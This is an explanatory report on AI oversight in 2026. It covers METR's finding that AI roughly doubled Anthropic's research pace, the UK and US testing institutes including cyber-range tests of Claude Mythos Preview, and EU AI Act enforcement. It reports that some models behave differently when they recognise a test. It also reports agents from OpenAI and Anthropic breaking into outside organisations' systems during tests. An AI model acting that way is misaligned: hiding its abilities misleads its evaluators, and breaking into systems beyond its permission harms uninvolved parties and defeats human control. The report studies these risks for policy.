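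Log-perplexity is useful for monitoring AI progress because it reflects better pretraining methods as well as larger clusters. Microsoft soon published a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, using the same tokens and test text as OpenAI. The score is similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But the measure does not capture anything done after pretraining. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a score of about 0.76. Mowshowitz doubts that this establishes a causal link, since many other things were improving at the same time.

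### METR's assessment inside Anthropic

AI now does some of the research that produces better methods. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much this speeds up progress. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November.

METR had unusually broad access. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and records of Anthropic's spending on AI agents, according to passages that Mowshowitz quotes. It also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and METR relied on two Anthropic researchers for much of the data collection and some of the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment but received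 free access to Anthropic's models.

METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the AECI. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the earlier pace meant that the task horizon doubled every six months, the new pace would mean that it doubles every 3.2 months. During the 18 months it might take to adopt a law, the horizon would then double 5.7 times instead of three.

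The size of the acceleration depends on the models and methods used.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| METR's main estimate, including those models | 1.9 times |
| METR's range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
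| METR's overall judgment for October 2026 | about 2 times, plausibly 1.3 or 3 |

The first figure comes from Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR says its figure is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October. Because the public can't test the unreleased models, the evidence they add for acceleration is the hardest to check.

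Bot Mutiny gives two possible reasons why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. Epoch's public index has grown steadily since late 2024, but this doesn't rule out an acceleration at Anthropic, because the index tracks the best released model from any company. It does mean that METR's estimate for one company can't be used as an estimate for the whole industry.

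METR warns that the AECI measures well-specified tasks, on which progress may be faster than on messier work. Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the past year's growth look too strong by comparison. But METR also saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and that the AECI had at times understated real-world impact.

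Much of METR's other evidence remains secret. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The cuts included estimates of acceleration in training, forecasts for future models and the division of progress between compute, data and algorithms, according to Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA*. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions, but readers have to trust its judgment on evidence that METR and Anthropic researchers found hard to interpret.

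There is some reason to trust the result. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the researchers were not simply confirming what they already believed. They also continued to disagree among themselves about it.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute may still account for much of each year's capability growth, but it would have had to grow faster than before to explain why progress sped up.

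METR guesses that AI use accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI's contribution Anthropic would still be progressing 1.18 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share grew later. Staff said AI mainly assists human researchers and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far.

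The public evidence on how much AI helps individual researchers is weak. In informal Slack polls, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR gave these answers very little weight, because people put little effort into them and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised the sample size, coarse questions and framing of the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report.

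Code output is easier to count but hard to interpret. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) argues that, if the code is as good and no wordier, this implies that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Kwa presents this as a personal conclusion that others at METR disagree with.

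Indirect reasoning suggests a much larger effect on researchers than on progress. Ajeya Cotra, who did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, sets out the argument in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Suppose training compute contributes $c$ doublings of effective compute a year and better methods contribute $a$. If compute keeps its old pace, methods must improve $k$ times as fast to double the total:

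$$c + ka = 2(c+a), \qquad k = 2 + \frac{c}{a}.$$

$k$ is 3 when compute and methods contribute equally, and 2.5 when methods contribute twice as much as compute. Cotra uses 2.5 to 3 as a reasonable estimate, then widens the range to 2 to 3.

Finding better methods requires both researchers and computers to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, progress on methods is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute. Making progress two to three times faster by adding only labour therefore takes four to nine times as much of it. Cotra raises the present figure to perhaps ten times, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. This is close to the staff's estimate of 12, but the match is not strong confirmation, because the model can give a wide range of answers and METR had good reasons to distrust the poll.

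In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) disputes the assumption that experiment compute kept to its earlier trend. If AI made researchers faster, Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%, using a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and research compute 0.45.

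In this model, doubling progress on methods takes 3.5 times as much labour if research compute stays fixed, but only twice as much if research compute also doubles. METR excludes training compute, but that does not rule out growth in research compute, since a company can spend much more on small experiments without making its largest training runs grow any faster.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano also attribute much of the acceleration to increased inputs, such as money and chips. On this view, it should weaken if spending stops rising. Tadepalli concludes that regulations could slow progress by restricting research compute, which limits on the largest training runs would not cover.

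Neither side can prove from the public record how large a share its explanation accounts for, because Anthropic removed the relevant breakdown. The two explanations also overlap, so the disagreement is partly about what to count. If Anthropic bought more research compute because AI had made its researchers faster, the extra compute is an input in Tadepalli's accounting but also an indirect effect of AI.

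Some of the acceleration may have happened without extra labour or compute. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that reinforcement learning made progress easier for a time, so the same effort produced larger gains.

METR found no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress within 12 months, but its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in this finding. Cotra says that if each gain speeds up the next, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Davidson accepts that a doubled pace rules out the strongest claims that scarce compute will prevent AI from accelerating research, but he thinks a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow progress later.

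### Anthropic's own account

A few months earlier, Anthropic had given the public a lower estimate of how much AI sped up research than it gave privately. Its public August risk report stated that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

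Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at about double the earlier pace, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 mattered even though it is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

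Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he acknowledged the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of progress "in the coming weeks".

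McCandlish's defence is plausible for new training methods, since competitors could copy them. It is weaker for summary measurements, because a score doesn't reveal how a company achieved it. OpenAI published its log-perplexity scores soon afterwards, even though they showed competitors where it stood. But Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, and Mowshowitz points out that securities law could make it risky for the company to release similar figures before its quiet period ends on 14 December.

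## Government AI safety institutes

METR could study Anthropic's research only on Anthropic's terms. Governments wanted their own testers, so from 2023 they set up safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Like METR, these institutes have depended on AI companies' permission to test.

### Founding dates and changes of name

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's launch, the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a meeting that year at which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI's abilities were accelerating. Sunak recalled that the pace surprised "even them". In November, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park, he announced a permanent institute.

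The Biden administration founded a US institute in the same month, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Both countries created this new type of public body about a year after ChatGPT's launch. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched an international network of such institutes. Countries could join without a working institute, and Australia, a founding member, didn't open its own until 2026.

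All three bodies have dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of regulation "under the guise of national security". By February 2026 the AI Security Institute was calling the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In September 2026 Trump told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports. The US body is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

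Despite the centre's new name, its core function stayed largely the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It tests leading models for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. But its mandate now also has a political side. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it also assesses foreign models and represents US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. Its 2026 evaluations include two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Foreign regulators may trust its findings less because it also lobbies against their rules.

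### Money, staff and powers

The UK's AI Security Institute receives £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff, according to its *About* page. It also has priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised the institute another £120 million in October 2026. That is almost two years of funding at the current rate.

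The US centre received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop. Over those three years, METR's task horizon rose from a few minutes to more than 16 hours. IFP, a think tank, puts the centre's operating budget higher, at $15 million, and estimates that the centre needs at least $84 million a year for the work the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it. Britain already spends about that much, at £66 million (roughly $88 million).

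Congressman Jay Obernolte proposed raising the US institute's budget to $100 million in 2026, but Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, still put it at about $10 million at the end of November. Kornbluh contrasts this with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs. The agency must review every new drug before it can be sold, so the comparison is more useful for estimating what an AI licensing system would cost than for judging a testing laboratory's budget.

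More money would not entirely solve the hiring problem. Staff at the UK institute, apart from senior leaders, earn at most £145,000 a year, and The New York Times reports that many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there.

Neither institute can order a company to do anything. The UK institute has no regulatory power, and the US centre works through voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with it since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced or no safeguards so that testers can see capabilities that refusals would otherwise hide.

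### The tests of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. It gave the UK institute access for testing, and no other government body outside the United States received access.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, the model has to find hidden text in a deliberately vulnerable system. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of the expert-level tasks of this kind. Mythos Preview succeeded on these tasks 73% of the time.

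These tasks test single skills, while a real attack requires many steps in sequence. The institute therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment.

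The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement, or about 5% of the doubling time if capability doubles every four months. Few public bodies have reported on a new technology that quickly. The institute did not publish how long its testers had the model, so testing may have taken longer than six days.

In May the AI Security Institute reported on a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model.

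| Cyber range | April report | May report |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | completed in 3 of 10 attempts | completed in 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | not completed | completed in 3 of 10 attempts |

The first row alone is weak evidence of improvement. Two equally able models, each completing the range a little under half the time, would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer version also completed a range that the older one had failed to complete, which makes a real gain much more likely.

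A test result applies only to the checkpoint tested, and a company can have a stronger one within weeks. Epoch AI distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview from a much stronger April version, which Anthropic gave to participants in Project Glasswing, its restricted-access programme. The institute's first report apparently described a weaker model than the one the participants used.

The results could overstate or understate the model's ability. The ranges had no active defenders, and setting off alarms did not count against the model, so the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. But the institute limited how much text the model could process in each attempt, and performance was still improving at that limit.

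The company and British security agencies see the results, but the public sees only part of them because the institute keeps much of its research private. On 7 September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), cited the institute's May figures on how fast cyber abilities were growing in a statement to Parliament. *Artificial intelligence update* also covered the summer's agent incidents, including one at the institute itself. The underlying growth estimate dated from February, seven months before the statement, which at the estimated rate was long enough for more than one further doubling. Narayan added, however, that the most recent models had exceeded the trend.

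The UK institute could not have delayed the release of Mythos Preview if Anthropic had planned one. Anthropic had already decided to withhold the model, and the institute's tests gave outsiders a reason to believe the company's claims. This was useful because some people argued that Mythos Preview was barely better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI explains that they were relying partly on results for the early version, and that tests of the April version, including the institute's, supported a different conclusion.

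Two and a half years after its founding, the UK institute could independently evaluate one of the world's most capable models within days of its announcement. This greatly shortened the time needed to notice a change in capabilities, which is the first stage of a response. The later stages still depend on ministers, legislators and the AI companies.

### Where testing falls short

When access is voluntary, the company decides which version of a model testers receive, when they receive it and what they are told about it. Accounts conflict on how much testers are told. The AI Security Institute claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, while The New York Times reports that the institute's researchers receive no information about how top models are trained. Both could be accurate if companies discuss their safety methods but keep their training methods secret.

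Having no legal power may also help the testers. A company has less reason to hide a weakness from people who can only advise it, and it might be more reluctant to share a model without safeguards if the testers could block its release. This arrangement works only as long as the company wants to cooperate.

The United States made pre-release testing more formal in June 2026 but kept it voluntary. Under an executive order, companies can give the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the testing framework is confidential and neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or disclose who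 took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive", but outsiders can't check whether the review changed anything without published results.

Thirty days is also short for studying a model that can work for many hours without help. But a longer window would achieve little without harder tests, and the UK institute was running out of them. The longest task in its main cyber suite takes a person 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The institute could still calculate a task horizon only because it limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task, far below the 100 million it allowed on the ranges. By May the model had completed both ranges too. The institute is now building ranges with active defences.

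Passing a test may also reveal little about how a model behaves elsewhere. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, says it is very difficult to make results informative outside a test's exact settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford University, adds that results become less reliable as testers move from single models to systems of several agents, because more things can vary.

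Some models make this harder by changing their behaviour when they recognise a test, which Bengio and colleagues report has happened in laboratory studies and developers' own evaluations. A model that holds back on a test of ability gets a score that is too low. This can't explain Mythos Preview's high scores, but it could make a later model look safe. On a test of conduct, good behaviour may show only that the model recognised the test. The UK institute is studying the problem, but a government that relied on a clean result today would be taking a risk.

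Political support has been much steadier in Britain than in the United States. The UK institute kept its role after Labour replaced Sunak's Conservatives in 2024, and its funding is growing. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow.

In the United States, officials pushed out the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, had moved across the country and given up Anthropic shares to take the job. The White House was concerned about Burns's ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. In June a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the White House was reining in the centre. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House,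 according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites The Information.

A White House official attributed the October plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Moving the leaders closer to the president's advisers could give the test results more influence but also make unwelcome results easier to suppress. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* asks Congress to authorise the centre in law, partly to protect its mission from political turnover. Former Trump officials founded the think tank, so worry about the centre's stability isn't confined to the administration's opponents. Despite the turmoil, the centre was still testing in May, when its agreements covered more companies than ever.

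### The shared evidence and its dilemma

Most governments have no laboratory that could test a frontier model, and they can't see other countries' secret results. They can use the International AI Safety Report, a review of the published science that grew out of the Bletchley summit. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and 30 countries, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD back it. The first full edition came out in January 2025. The report assesses evidence and leaves policy choices to governments.

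The report's best-known idea is the "evidence dilemma", which arises because AI capabilities can advance faster than researchers can study their risks. Governments that act on thin evidence may impose ineffective or unnecessary measures, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared for a sudden harm, possibly one it can no longer prevent. In Collingridge's dilemma, control becomes harder over years, whereas here the harm may follow within months of the first clear warning.

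Governments can ease the dilemma by deciding in advance what they will do if a specified warning sign appears, so that they can act faster when it does. They can also require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it, so that missing evidence holds up the release. The institutes' tests can supply the warning signs, but the institutes do not have the legal powers needed to impose such a requirement on developers.

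In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with extra protections against helping users develop biological or other weapons of mass destruction. According to Bengio and colleagues, the companies could not prove that the models posed such risks, but could not rule it out either. They added the protections voluntarily, without waiting for conclusive evidence.

The report's annual schedule was also a problem. Reasoning models were new in January 2025 and their implications were uncertain, but by October millions of people used them every day. Bengio's team concluded that a single annual report could not keep up and published the first of its shorter Key Updates that month, nine months after the full edition. With a doubling time of four months, evidence is three doublings old after a year and just over two after nine months.

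Faster publication helps most with test scores, which researchers can produce within days of getting access to a model. Effects on society take longer to measure because people must first adopt the models and researchers must then collect data. In October 2025 Bengio and colleagues still found limited effects on the labour market as a whole and mixed evidence on productivity. Policymakers had a more recent report, but still had little evidence on which to base decisions about these questions.

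## The EU AI Act

The European Union gave its regulators the legal powers that the safety institutes lack. Under the AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand documents from AI developers, test their models, restrict sales of those models in the EU and fine the developers. The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission could begin enforcing that chapter on 2 August 2026, three years and eight months after ChatGPT's launch.

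### From proposal to enforcement

The Commission proposed the law in April 2021. The draft regulated AI by use, banning a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and putting duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. This approach did not suit general-purpose models, which can screen applicants, write poems and debug code.

EU laws of this kind need the agreement of both the elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments. According to European Sources Online, the Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's launch. That text had a short part on general-purpose AI but left the Commission to work out the actual requirements later. The Parliament's position of June 2023 put duties directly on the developers of general-purpose models, and on 9 December 2023 the negotiators reached a political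 agreement that included these duties. The law entered into force on 1 August 2024, and KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024) sets out the stages in which it was due to apply.

| Stage | Date | Months after ChatGPT's launch |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | April 2021 | 19 months before |
| Political agreement | 9 December 2023 | 12 |
| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | 20 |
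| First bans apply | 2 February 2025 | 26 |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 32 |
| Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 44 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | 60 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products apply | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | 68 |

The last two dates come from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026.

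Negotiators agreed on rules for general-purpose models about a year after ChatGPT's launch. Another 32 months passed before the Commission could enforce them. Legislators had planned most of that delay because companies needed time to prepare and the Commission had to create an enforcement body, the AI Office.

Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Grok 4 came out about three weeks before the cut-off, and GPT-5 five days after it. This grace period matters little at the frontier, because well before the Commission could enforce the rules, the leading companies had released stronger models that do not qualify for it.

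### What developers of the most capable models must do

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build products on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training content. Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means that their unusually strong capabilities could cause harm on a large scale across the EU. The provider of such a model must:

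- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks that could come from its development, sale or use;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against cyberattacks.

Releasing a model under an open licence does not remove these duties, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains.

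A duty to "assess and reduce" risks does not specify which dangers a company should test for, or how bad a result has to be before it should hold back a release. Independent experts filled in some of these details in a Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

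That chapter sets out a procedure for meeting the duties. The company first writes a framework for judging and handling risks. For each new model, it has to examine at least four dangers: loss of human control, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It defines levels of risk for each danger, mostly by what the model can do, and decides in advance which levels it will accept. It then tests the model, normally with outside evaluators as well as its own staff. If the risk is unacceptable, the company has to add safeguards or keep the model off the market. It reports on all this to the AI Office, normally by the time of release.

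After release, the company has to keep monitoring the model. The Code sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved, whether or not EU regulators have noticed the incident. The company has two days if the incident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. These are by far the shortest time limits in the system.

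The Code's main weakness is that each company decides how much risk is acceptable. The AI Office can challenge that judgment, but it knows less about the model than the company does. The Code is also voluntary. A company that has not signed must show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties. For companies that have signed, the European Parliament and Council confirmed in 2026 that signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

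### The compute threshold

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has the capabilities that create systemic risk. A practical advantage of using compute rather than test scores is that a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so it can notify the Commission early. The Act gives the company two weeks to do so once it knows that it will cross the threshold.

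GPT-4 had passed the threshold nine months before the negotiators agreed on the Act, and Google announced Gemini Ultra three days before the agreement. The figures in the table are Epoch AI's estimates, except the one for Llama 3.1, which Meta published.

| Model | Released or announced | Training compute | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2 times |
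| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 5 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4 times |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 50 times |

By June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The threshold is about half of GPT-4's training compute but only 2% of Grok 4's. It once covered only the one or two largest models in the world, but it now also covers models far behind the frontier, so the AI Office has to divide its attention among them all.

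Better training methods cause the opposite problem, because capable models can fall below the threshold. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, the slower of the estimates discussed earlier, a developer could have matched GPT-4 with less than 10²⁵ FLOP by about December 2023, nine months after its release and the month of the political agreement. By August 2026, when enforcement began, the same performance would have needed about 6% of the threshold.

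A model as good as GPT-4 is no longer a great worry, but the same arithmetic applies to later models. If a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 turned out to have a dangerous ability, other developers could reach that ability below the threshold about 27 months later. The presumption would not cover these lower-compute models, which are the hardest to track.

Training after pretraining makes compute an even poorer guide to capability, as the comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 showed. The Act's preamble counts fine-tuning and synthetic data generation toward the compute total, but the Act gives each operation the same weight regardless of how much capability it adds.

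A company whose model exceeds the threshold can still argue that the model lacks the relevant capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria that include test results, the number of business users and the model's ability to act autonomously. An outdated threshold therefore leaves a gap only if the Commission does not use this power.

### How the Act can change

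Legislators expected the threshold to become outdated, so they let the Commission change it, or supplement it with benchmarks, through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that does not need a full legislative procedure. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. A new threshold could take effect within about six months of the Commission adopting it, while the Act itself took 39 months from proposal to entry into force.

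The Commission does not appear to have used this power by December 2026, or to have designated any model below the threshold. Legislators amended dozens of articles through the Omnibus but did not change the figure of 10²⁵.

A scientific panel can also formally warn the AI Office that a model poses a concrete risk in the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts only in June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). This was 22 months after the Act entered into force, so nobody could have issued such an alert about any model of 2024 or 2025. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models and on AI systems that improve themselves. The Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* describes the meeting's subjects but mentions no formal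 alert.

Revising the Code of Practice should be the easiest change, since it needs no legislation. The Omnibus made it easier by requiring the Commission only to assess whether a code covers the Act's duties and publish the result, so a future revision may be quicker to adopt. But it also removed the Commission's option to approve a code by formal decision and make it valid throughout the EU, so the Commission can no longer use that route to extend a code to companies that did not sign it. No revision of the Code has been made public so far.

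Ordinary legislation is the only method the EU has clearly used, and it was faster than its reputation suggests. The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The process took eight months, a fifth of the time the original Act took.

The Omnibus loosened the law in some respects but also tightened it, banning AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, even though the Commission's guidelines on it were still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027. On the same day, the Commission used another law, the Digital Services Act, to question Google, Apple and Meta about "nudification" apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU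 bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

### Enforcement up to December 2026

From 2 August, the Commission could evaluate general-purpose models and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It could also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing.

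The requests came in two sets. Developers of some of the most advanced models had to explain how they secured their models, used outside evaluators and monitored models after release. More than 30 other companies received questions about copyright and training data. Mondaq describes them as providers that had not published detailed summaries of their training content or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Publication had been required for a year by then, though some of these companies may have offered only older models, for which the deadline was 2027.

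The harder cases concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 6 November the office sent both companies more specific questions, asking how many incidents had happened, which models were involved and whether any had occurred in Europe.

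Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had filed incident reports as the Act requires. She acknowledged that these did not give the Commission an overall picture and that it had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A reporting duty can't solve that problem, even with a very short deadline.

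The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had announced no fines or findings that a provider had broken the rules.

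Four months is too short to call that a failure. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened formal proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it two years later. If a case against an AI company took as long, the decision would come around the end of 2028, when the company would probably have stopped selling the models involved. A fine could still deter other companies. The power to demand changes or restrict access matters much more for the risk from a current model, but the Commission has not yet tested how quickly it can use that power.

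It may also lose on the law, because the Act may not cover a model that escapes from a test (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, and some lawyers conclude that the incidents fall outside it. But the Act also requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's "development", a duty that would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Bloomberg reports that officials could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exclusion covers only the period before release, so the Act may apply differently to a model already on sale.

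The second interpretation is better for safety and seems closer to the purpose of the rules on systemic risk. But a court might disagree, and it could take years to decide. Negotiators wrote the exclusion in 2023, when a model under test mostly produced text for its testers to read, so they had little reason to imagine a test harming a company that wasn't involved.

The AI Office has few staff for this work. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical ability to enforce its rules on advanced models. Virkkunen answered that about 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, Agence Europe reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than twice that many technical staff, though it has no law to enforce.

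The Omnibus increased the AI Office's workload by making it the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The European Parliament and Council also required "adequate resources" for the office, but left the amount to the normal budget process.

### Two readings of the delay

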